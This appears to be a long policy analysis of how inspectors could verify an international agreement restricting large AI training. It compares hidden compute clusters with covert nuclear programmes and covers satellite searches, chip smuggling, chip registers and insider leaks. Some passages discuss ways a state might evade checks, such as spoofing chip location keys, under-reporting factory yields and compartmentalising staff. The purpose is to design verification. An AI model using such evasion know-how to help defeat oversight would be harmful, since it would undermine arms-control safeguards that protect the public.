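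Epoch's researchers have sometimes found data centres by searching images of an area. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while searching for one of Meta's. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, the researchers learned that some of the buildings were in Madison County. They searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the design from an Amazon data centre in Indiana. American analysts found al-Kibar in much the same way, after a tip about the region.

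The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images are much use for finding data centres, even very large ones, without such a tip, and it regards automated searching as mostly an idea for the future. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They cite Joshua Clymer's test of a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

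The result is encouraging, but recognising data centres in a sample is easier than finding one hidden among all the large buildings in a country. Suppose a country has 100,000 big industrial buildings and the program wrongly flags one in a hundred. Analysts looking for one secret site would then have about 1,000 false leads to check. They could rule out many with infrared images, power records or other intelligence, but some would probably need a visit. Baker and colleagues likewise expect satellite and infrared images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

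Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis and assumes no deliberate concealment. They judge that a cluster of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and sources that public researchers lack.

### Lawful sites and more efficient chips

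A secret cluster would also sit among a growing number of legal data centres. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. It came with a warning that this was probably too low, because it missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. The total is almost certainly higher now. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) puts the number of AI data centres that companies and governments had built or announced in China alone by mid-2024 at more than 250, a figure it takes from an institute linked to the Chinese government.

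The large number of ordinary data centres would be less of a problem if a treaty required states to declare all their large ones. Analysts could compare the list with what they saw, and anything that looked like a large data centre but was missing from the list would be suspicious. A cheating state would therefore have to disguise its site as something else or add undeclared halls to a declared site, much as Iraq put undeclared nuclear facilities at its declared Tuwaitha site.

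More efficient chips are a more lasting problem, because they reduce the power and cooling needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI's estimates for two working data centres, in *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*, show how much the type of chip matters. The last column shows the IT power that 100,000 H100e would need at each site's efficiency.

| Site | H100e | IT power | IT power for 100,000 H100e |
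|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 210 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW | 249 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 119 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 44 MW |

If Google's projected efficiency became typical, the reference cluster's signature would shrink to about a third of its present size within two years. A site with 10 megawatts of IT power could then hold about 23,000 H100e and reach 10²⁶ operations in roughly four months, which would put it at the limit of what Clymer's program could recognise.

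A state that depended on Chinese chips would need much more power for the same computing. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's Ascend chips and needs almost twice as much power as Omaha, and Epoch projects no improvement by 2028. Export controls that keep the most efficient chips out of China therefore make any secret Chinese cluster larger and hotter, which might help inspectors, though smuggled chips would remove this effect.

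### Underground and underwater sites

Building inside a mountain would hide the data centre, as it did the centrifuges at Fordow, but the operators would still have to remove the heat. At 200 watts per machine, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would have used about 0.6 megawatts. The reference cluster uses more than 200 times as much power, so it would need far larger ventilation or cooling systems. Digging also leaves entrances and heaps of earth that satellites can photograph.

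Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a more likely way to evade a treaty than underwater ones, and think that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still. Deliveries and staff would attract little attention at such a building. This approach is closer to what Iraq and Syria did than to what Iran did.

Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale off the Chinese coast. Once a large one was working, satellites would probably not detect it or its heat. Its construction would be much easier to notice, because it would require specialised shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships.

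Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the reference cluster would have one every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, but some common faults require someone to unplug and clean a connector by hand, which is hard to do on the seabed. Sending down a repair crew would also give observers another chance to notice the site.

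### The military complex near Beijing

On 30 January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. The site covers about 1,500 acres, and the finished complex would be at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Current and former US officials told the newspaper that American intelligence was watching closely (AsiaNews, 2025). Planet Labs supplied the satellite images, and a former US intelligence official thought the site was probably a secure command centre with partly buried bunkers (Construction Briefing, 2025). Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* says intelligence officers believe the complex could shelter military leaders in a nuclear war.

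In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that the complex might have another purpose, as cover for a secret AI data centre. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Webster points out that the site is large and heavily guarded, shows signs of underground construction and has access to a lake that could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

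Webster calls this a possibility and says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. The argument from size is weak, because the reference cluster's hall would occupy about 0.3 per cent of the area. Nearly any large military base would have room for one, and many are near water. Webster rightly adds that China would try to hide the evidence of any such programme, but this means that finding nothing can never count against the theory. American analysts reasoned similarly about Iraq before 2003.

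Analysts could test the theory by looking for the substantial power supply and the outlet for heat that a large cluster would need. If it used the lake for cooling, the water might be unusually warm. Webster, who is not an imagery specialist, looked for signs of data centre equipment and found none. Until somebody finds some, the former official's explanation is the better one. But as at Fordow, the images alone cannot prove what is inside.

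Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They would also monitor buildings, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target because only a few companies can make them.

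## Buying the parts for a secret cluster and for a secret nuclear plant

Governments have tried for decades to catch secret nuclear programmes through their purchases, but have missed a great deal. Their worst failure was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company involved in building an enrichment plant, and he took European centrifuge designs home. He then built a group of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's bomb programme. As Albright and Hinderstein recount in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, he and his partners on four continents later used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

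### The workshops and the front companies

Iran became the network's first big customer in 1987. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled the network's money and shipping, later told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in the mid-1990s. He said the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004).

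Libya wanted a whole enrichment plant. After receiving two sample P-2 centrifuges in September 2000, it ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Each centrifuge has about a hundred different components, so the network had to find roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year.

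The network split the work among small firms. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets. The South African company Tradefin made the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it out. SCOPE, a Malaysian factory, made stationary aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of the total. The IAEA eventually traced suppliers to 13 countries. Most of the goods went to Dubai with false documents about who would use them, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. According to Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Tahir used his company SMB Computers as a front.

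SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff and normally cut parts for cars and the oil industry. For Tahir's order it bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades that no export rule covered. The staff thought they were making oil and gas equipment. Tahir had installed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, as a consultant. Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. Staff told the police that he also erased the drawings from the factory's computer.

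The Malaysian police showed photographs of the parts to local nuclear experts, who could not confirm that they came from centrifuges. American and European officials said the parts had few uses other than enrichment, the Taipei Times (2004) reported. The police may have been eager to clear a Malaysian company, but an aluminium flange for a centrifuge does look much like any other flange. The full cargo list was more revealing because it included 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings, which strongly suggests one of each for 2,208 machines.

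### The seizure of the BBC China

Western intelligence agencies had suspected since the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges. In the mid-1990s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq discovered that Khan had offered Baghdad centrifuges and a bomb design in 1990. The Iraqis had feared a trap and asked for a sample. Albright and Hinderstein blame the long delay on Pakistani governments, which denied everything, and on Washington, which repeatedly put other interests first. For much of this time, inaction was a bigger problem than a lack of clues.

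By 2000 American and British agencies had infiltrated the network. They followed its members, recorded their conversations and, according to Frontline World, penetrated the SCOPE factory. They let the trade continue for several years to learn more about it.

In 2003 they followed SCOPE's fourth shipment to Dubai, where somebody relabelled it as used machinery and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. On 4 October the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) cites an account in which officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. American military trucks then took the five containers to a guarded warehouse.

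Even with such good intelligence, the agencies missed some of the ship's cargo, centrifuge parts from Turkey that went on to Libya. Tahir told the police that he had sent another Turkish consignment two weeks after the seizure, and that it arrived too.

Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States about its weapons. It renounced its nuclear programme that December and handed over the equipment, including the Turkish parts. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. According to RUSI, no comparable network came to light in the next two decades, and no seizure was as important.

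Libya never received the rotating parts for its 10,000 centrifuges. Tradefin had tried to make the rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and failed. The network could get casings from a factory whose staff thought they were for the oil industry, but rotors needed a special material and skills that few workshops had.

### Why specialised orders are revealing

Few lawful buyers need maraging steel tubes sized for a centrifuge, or the ring magnets that hold its rotor upright, so an order for either is suspicious even before anyone knows its destination. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, keeps a control list of equipment and materials that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, according to its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2013). After the Khan affair, the group's members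 also agreed to adopt laws that let them block the export of an unlisted item if they suspect it is for a weapon.

A buyer can reveal a secret programme without obtaining anything. According to Marinova (2014), several governments pass the IAEA details of enquiries that reach specialist suppliers, and the agency's analysts check whether the enquiries fit what the state has declared. The IAEA Bulletin's *Unfair Trade* (2009) also describes an effort to collect refused export applications. In 2005, Albright and Hinderstein found that the agency did not routinely hear about refusals, and that exporting states did not tell one another about the sales they approved.

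Purchases can also mislead, as Iraq's aluminium tubes did in 2002, and they reveal less about a state that can make its own centrifuges. Kemp, who studied 21 centrifuge programmes, told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. The hard part now is running a competent research programme, which Libya could not do. States that can run one need a supplier like Khan much less, so they place fewer orders that foreign governments could notice.

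### The parts of an AI cluster

Advanced AI chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. No country currently makes them entirely by itself, and a factory like SCOPE could not make even a crude AI chip. A state without its own chip industry has to buy finished chips. The rest of a cluster is easier to obtain, as the table shows.

| Part | Purpose | Leading makers | What a large order suggests |
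|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Do the calculations | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei design them; TSMC makes most of them | An AI data centre, usually a lawful one |
| High-bandwidth memory | Holds data right beside the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Somebody is making AI chips |
| Fast network switches | Let thousands of chips share results | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista, Cisco | A large computing cluster |
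| Transformers | Reduce the voltage of grid electricity | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, many Chinese firms | Any heavy user of power |
| Cooling equipment | Removes heat | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Carrier, many others | A data centre or a large building |

High-bandwidth memory is the closest counterpart to maraging steel, because it has few other uses and three companies make nearly all of it. But it normally comes attached to the AI chip, so tracking it separately would help expose a state that made its own chips, but not one that bought them from Nvidia. Electrical transformers and cooling equipment would be useful mainly as supporting evidence about a site already under suspicion.

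A secret cluster would also cost far more than a secret centrifuge plant. Chips in two of the smuggling cases collected by Epoch AI were worth about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion. The CIA believed that Libya had paid Khan's network $100 million, though RUSI repeats a former CIA director's story that the Libyans thought the price was $200 million. A state would need fewer chips if it bought newer ones, since each does the work of several H100s, but it would still need tens of thousands.

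A purchase of chips for a secret cluster would not stand out much, because companies lawfully buy AI chips in the millions. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the reference cluster would be less than half of one per cent of that. An order for 2,208 AI chips is ordinary business, but an order for that many centrifuge casings should alarm anybody who knows what they are. To catch a cheat, inspectors would need to know where the chips went after the sale.

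### How many chips escape export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the number of chips smuggled in is a rough measure of how much the authorities miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about six and a half times the reference cluster.

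Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One starts with chips alleged in indictments and press investigations to have left lawful supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

The other approach starts from the black market inside China. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000 chips. The final estimate averages the distributions from the two approaches, with more weight on the first.

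The two results are reassuringly close, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The biggest uncertainty is the proportion of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes a median of about 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk was lower, at 452,000, but well within Epoch's range for the total.

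A single case can involve more computing power than the reference cluster. American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch estimates the chips at about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that most of the servers did.

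Public records show far fewer chips. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records covering about six months and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Trade data showed another 50 shipments that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 540 chips at $25,000 each. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total, and Epoch's estimate suggests that the undercount is very large.

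The university contracts show how little a buyer needs to hide. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that many of the chips were part of large orders for mixed equipment. A state institute bought four Nvidia A100s for a "refined communications management platform". One of Peking University's contracts, for a medical AI platform, included a restricted Nvidia network switch. These stated purposes may well be true, but a monitor reading such contracts could not easily tell a hospital's computers from part of a secret cluster.

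A state could probably hide fewer chips under a treaty than the smuggling figures suggest. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and American officials have no right to enter Chinese data centres and count the chips. A treaty could ban holding unreported chips and give inspectors the right to enter and count. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, and a cheating state would have to collect enough of them for a training run. On the other hand, most of today's smugglers are businesses working for profit, while a government could use its intelligence services and would be willing to pay double.

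### Tracking each chip

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips partly because a state could easily hide small data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts. They also note that a treaty would restrict AI work, whereas most data centres in 2024 did other things. If inspectors had to visit every large data centre, they would ask to enter sensitive government sites that contained no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, so inspectors could start counting chips at a small number of places.

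The aim would be a chain of custody, a verified record of where each chip is and who holds it, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would record every chip as it left the production line. The owner would then report each sale or move, and inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras to check that none left unannounced. Broken chips would stay on the record until inspectors had seen them destroyed. Scher and Thiergart think such physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them.

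Future chips could also report their own location by answering a signal from a trusted server, which would time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than one millisecond, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server. Each chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. If a state extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and the register would show the chip in a declared data centre when it was somewhere else.

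Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a state has declared 2 million chips and secretly removed 100,000 of them, or 5 per cent. If inspectors choose *n* chips at random from the register and ask to see them, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 59 checks, inspectors would be 95 per cent confident of detecting the removal. If the state had removed only 10,000 chips, they would need about 600, which is still very few.

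Mistakes in the records would make this harder. If owners had lost track of one chip in a thousand, 600 checks would turn up at least one missing chip about 45 per cent of the time, even if the state was not cheating. Inspectors would have to give the owner time to find it and then check more chips before accusing anyone. The chips would also need identification that is hard to copy, or the state could show inspectors a different chip with the right serial number.

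Baker roughly calculated in 2023 that inspecting AI chips would probably cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale training in data centres. The number of chips has grown greatly since then, but the cost of random checks rises only slightly as the total increases.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. According to press reports that Epoch cites, Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e of computing power, slightly more than the reference cluster. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. Kondi found that the company's owners may have ties to China. A treaty inspector who found such a gap by counting chips could put a specific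 question to a specific company, which is much more useful than a satellite picture of an unexplained warehouse.

However, the register would cover only what the treaty defined as an AI chip, and the line between AI chips and other chips is unclear. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer might one day pool large numbers of gaming cards for training. C4ADS found that Shanghai Maritime University had already asked suppliers for ten gaming cards and two data-centre chips in the same tender. If a treaty had to track gaming cards too, it would extend to hardware that millions of people keep at home.

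### Chips bought before a treaty

A chain of custody that begins on the day a treaty takes effect does not cover the chips that a state already has. Inspectors would have to ask each state for a list of those chips and then look for omissions. Iraq left nearly 400 tonnes of uranium off its list of nuclear material in 1991.

Inspectors could check the manufacturers' sales records, but these follow a chip only to its first buyer, which may have been a front company. The records would also have to be extremely accurate, because an error of one per cent in the world total would be about 220,000 H100e, enough for two reference clusters. The problem would be worse in China, where the uncertainty about smuggling alone is more than a million H100e.

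Records can be incomplete even when a state has stopped hiding things. After 2003 Libya gave the IAEA prompt access to sites, people and documents beyond what its agreements required. Five years later the agency still could not fully reconstruct Libya's nuclear programme, partly because Libya had lost papers in repeated reorganisations. The agency called many of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it used when it lacked the evidence to confirm them. If inspectors could say only the same about a country's account of its AI chips, the country could still have enough undeclared chips for a large secret cluster.

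Old chips would eventually become less of a problem, since they break down and use more power than new ones, but they might remain dangerous for years. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, training that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. A hoard of old chips could therefore train a given forbidden model more easily each year, even as it fell behind the best new clusters.

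Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking chips well before there is a treaty. They suggest, for example, tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, which would leave fewer scattered chips to find later. This would not help with a government that was already planning to keep some chips back, and such a government would have a strong reason to buy early.

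### Chips from a state's own factories

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend chips. A state that controls the factory also controls the first entry in the chain of custody, so inspectors would need to be inside the factory before they could trust the chip count.

A secret chip factory would be much harder to build than a secret centrifuge workshop. Advanced chip plants cost billions of dollars and depend on highly specialised machines, many of which only a few foreign companies make. This makes chips easier to control than centrifuges for now, but China is working hard to replace the foreign machines. If it succeeds, foreign governments will lose most of the evidence they now get from its purchases, as they did when states learned to build their own centrifuges.

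It would be simpler to cheat at a factory that everyone knows about, by reporting too few chips. Manufacturers print chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and many of the chips turn out to be faulty. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips as large as an H100. Suppose a factory processes 20,000 wafers a year and half of the chips work, but it tells inspectors that only 40 per cent do. It would then have

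20,000 × 60 × 0.1 = 120,000 chips

that were not on any register. If each was as powerful as an H100, this would be more than enough for the reference cluster.

To stop a state from passing off working chips as rejects, inspectors could test the rejected chips themselves and watch the factory destroy them. They could also compare the number of declared chips with purchases of high-bandwidth memory. An H100 uses five stacks of it, so 120,000 hidden chips of the same design would need 600,000 stacks that the declared chips could not account for. That check would fail if the state also made its own memory and lied about the output, though engineers at the chip and memory factories would know the real figures.

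## How many people must keep the secret

A state that hid part of its chip factory's output would need the factory's engineers to stay silent, along with everyone who built, supplied or ran the secret cluster. The personnel-based layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, from whistleblower programmes to national intelligence, all rely on how hard it is to keep so many people quiet. How well they work depends on the size of the group and on what might persuade someone in it to talk.

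### The size of the workforce

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report analysed in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). In an average month, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, left, and the project had to keep replacing them. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, took part before the war ended. Most of them built or ran the plants that made the bomb material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand staff.

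Estimates of the size of Iraq's nuclear workforce vary because they count different people. Davis and Kay give 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)* gives a figure of about 7,000 for the atomic energy commission and the weapons project combined in 1991. Experts told the New York Times that year that the programme had 10,000 or more. The programme had started small, and the Iraq Survey Group found that its enrichment office had no more than several hundred staff in 1982. According to exportcontrols.info, probably only a few hundred people were essential even at the end.

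Fordow and al-Kibar were single sites, so each presumably needed far fewer people than Iraq's whole programme.

For AI, the best public data on headcount come from the contributor lists in companies' technical papers. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models from 2023 and 2024.

| Project | People | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, June 1944 | 125,310 | Contractors' employees, including builders |
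| Iraq, 1991 | 7,000 to 27,000 | Scientists and technicians; the higher figure adds other workers |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | Named contributors, without Microsoft's staff |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | Named contributors |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | Named contributors |

The companies defined a contributor differently, so the lists do not show that Gemini took four times as much work as GPT-4. The lists also omit many people who built and maintained the data centres or worked for suppliers. Microsoft ran the computers that trained GPT-4, for example, but its engineers are not on OpenAI's list. These omissions matter for a hidden cluster because the missing people would know where the building is. A secret project could do without the staff who turn a model into a product, but it would still need on-site technicians for the frequent repairs that Teague and colleagues describe.

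A secret cluster might therefore need about 300 researchers and engineers, and perhaps 5,000 people in total, counting builders, technicians, guards and suppliers. The second number is a guess, but it is useful as a high estimate.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of leaking the secret in any year, whatever the others do. Over *t* years the expected number of leaks is *Npt*, and the chance of at least one is

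1 − exp(−*Npt*).

Grimes (2016) used a nearly identical formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to argue that a faked Moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would soon have come to light. Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI.

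Grimes did not fit *p* to a body of data. He assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half, and worked backwards. For PRISM, he assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years. The simple formula then gives

*p* = ln 2 ÷ (30,000 × 6) = 3.9 × 10⁻⁶,

and Grimes's version gives 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million people. This was the lowest of the three values. The FBI case gave the highest, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 times as large. The table shows the chance of at least one leak in three years.

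| | 300 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest *p* (PRISM) | 0.4% | 6% |
| Highest *p* (FBI) | 20% | 97% |

A project of 5,000 people is either fairly safe or almost certain to leak, depending on which American scandal is used to estimate *p*. Grimes chose the low value to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The figure of 30,000 was the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 had known, *p* would be 30 times higher. But Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and including secrets that were kept would have lowered the estimate.

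### The model and the nuclear cases

Grimes's low estimate of each person's chance of leaking in a year implies a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak a year from the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The American public learned about the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet government had known for years. One of its sources, the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The most damaging leaks came from one of the project's smallest groups, whose members knew the most.

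Iraq's workforce grew over time, so a calculation has to add up the people involved in each year, as Grimes (2016) made clear in *Correction*. If the number of scientists and technicians rose steadily from 300 in 1982 to 7,000 in 1991, the total is about 33,000 person-years. The chance of a leak is then 13 per cent with the low *p*, and a leak is practically certain with the high one.

American analysts received a leaked report about Tarmiya before the war but did not believe it. The engineer who described Iraq's calutron project defected only after the country's defeat. A leak ends a secret only if somebody believes it, which usually requires details that others can check. Grimes's model instead treats the first leak as the end of the secret.

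The low value looks even less suitable for Fordow. If 200 people had to keep the plant's purpose secret for six years, the model would give a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak. Yet Britain had learned about the plant from Alireza Akbari by April 2008, if the press accounts are right. For a leak to have a 50 per cent chance, *p* would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁴, or 140 times the low value. Even if 5,000 people had known, *p* would have to be more than five times the low value. One leak cannot establish the true rate, but it suggests that the PRISM figure is too low for a project that foreign spies are looking for.

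Grimes's model counts only leaks by participants, accidental or deliberate, so it excludes those spies and all other outsiders. The photographs of Syria's reactor may have come from a hacked computer, in which case nobody at the project decided to talk. The same agencies would be just as willing to recruit staff at a secret AI cluster and break into its computers. But Grimes's three cases all come from a country with a free press, and people in a police state have far more to fear from talking. Spying would raise *p* and fear would lower it, but nobody has measured either effect.

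### Why the chance of a leak changes

Grimes restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a secret that has lasted ten years is as likely to come out next year as a new one. In real projects, the risk of exposure changes over time. A lost war or a change of government can make many people willing to talk at once, as happened in Iraq and Syria, while a visible arrest may silence everyone for a while. Grimes notes that if a conspiracy started removing its members, the rest might panic and become more likely to expose it.

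People also do not leak independently of one another. Colleagues have the same guards, the same pay and often the same opinion of their government. Suppose a secret project of 5,000 people is equally likely to be disciplined, with Grimes's low *p*, or leaky, with his high *p*. The chance of a leak within three years is 6 per cent with the low *p* and 97 per cent with the high one, so the overall chance is about 52 per cent. Putting the average *p* into the formula would instead give 85 per cent. Treating people as independent can therefore make a secret look much harder to keep than it is, and adding staff does little to raise the chance of a leak if the whole workforce is loyal.

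### What makes insiders talk or stay silent

The most detailed evidence on whistleblowers' motives comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 26 seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a factor in eight cases, although rewards were rarely available. Employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30, and four received death threats.

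The 30 people in the sample all spoke up, succeeded and became well known, and nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. The sample can show why people talk but not how often they do. It probably also understates the danger of speaking up, since a member of a secret state project might face prison or execution instead of a ruined career. Half of the 30 first complained inside their own organisation, which in a secret weapons laboratory could lead to an arrest before anyone outside heard the complaint.

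To object on moral grounds, staff must also believe that the work is wrong, and a government would presumably tell them that the project was defensive and that the other side was cheating too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that world leaders publicly declare that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence, even under orders. CIA director James Schlesinger set a precedent in 1973 when he ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Even if a leader who planned to cheat made the declaration insincerely, every recruit would still learn from it that the work was illegal.

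Some insiders might also fear what they were building. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that *Verifying Restrictions* builds on, Scher and colleagues expect that people involved in secret violations may themselves worry about the danger. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, agrees in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their AI work. Mulligan thinks some would respond to an appeal to help the West beat China, while others, who consider that contest trivial beside the risk to humanity, would want to hear that only the United States could develop AI with enough care.

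Foreign agencies could try to recruit insiders who fear advanced AI, though their chances may be small. The people most afraid of it are the least likely to join a secret project, and security officers would try to keep them out. Those who do join may share the fear but conclude that their own government is the safest one to build it.

Insiders who have contact with foreigners have people they could tell about the project and places they could go if they left. AI researchers publish their work, attend conferences abroad and receive job offers from foreign companies. A state can cut these ties, as Iraq did. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Saddam Hussein's government stopped its former nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and that in the late 1990s it gave nuclear and weapons staff large pay rises to keep them.

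A researcher who suddenly stops publishing may attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Scher proposes that treaty monitors follow public AI research, much as the IAEA reads nuclear literature. This has become less reliable as companies publish less of their best work, so a researcher may stop publishing simply because they have joined one.

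The state can also deter potential defectors by threatening to punish relatives who stay behind. Scher therefore suggests extending asylum to a whistleblower's family, which helps only if the family can get out. AI may also make it harder to meet a foreign agent. Mulligan expects it to make surveillance much cheaper by searching huge numbers of recordings for suspicious meetings or unusual routes. He still argues that human sources will become more valuable, because fake messages and videos will make electronic intelligence harder to trust. That may be right, but human sources can also become more valuable because there are fewer of them.

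### Whether staff would recognise a violation

At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. A secret project would try to keep most of its staff from understanding that much. The vast majority of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what it was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. When Bill Wilcox asked at a job interview what he would be doing at Oak Ridge, he was told only that the work was secret.

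An AI project could divide knowledge among its staff in a similar way. A technician in a hall of 12,500 eight-chip servers would know it was a large AI cluster, but might not know that the government had failed to declare it. A researcher working remotely might know all about the model but believe the chips were in a declared data centre. An engineer who improved one part of the training software might not know how many operations the whole run would take.

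An undeclared data centre should be the easiest violation for ordinary staff to recognise. Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff among those who would have information about one. If the treaty published the addresses of all declared data centres, any of these people could discover the violation by checking whether the site was on the list. A false report about a training run inside a declared centre would be harder to spot, and mainly researchers and managers would be able to notice it.

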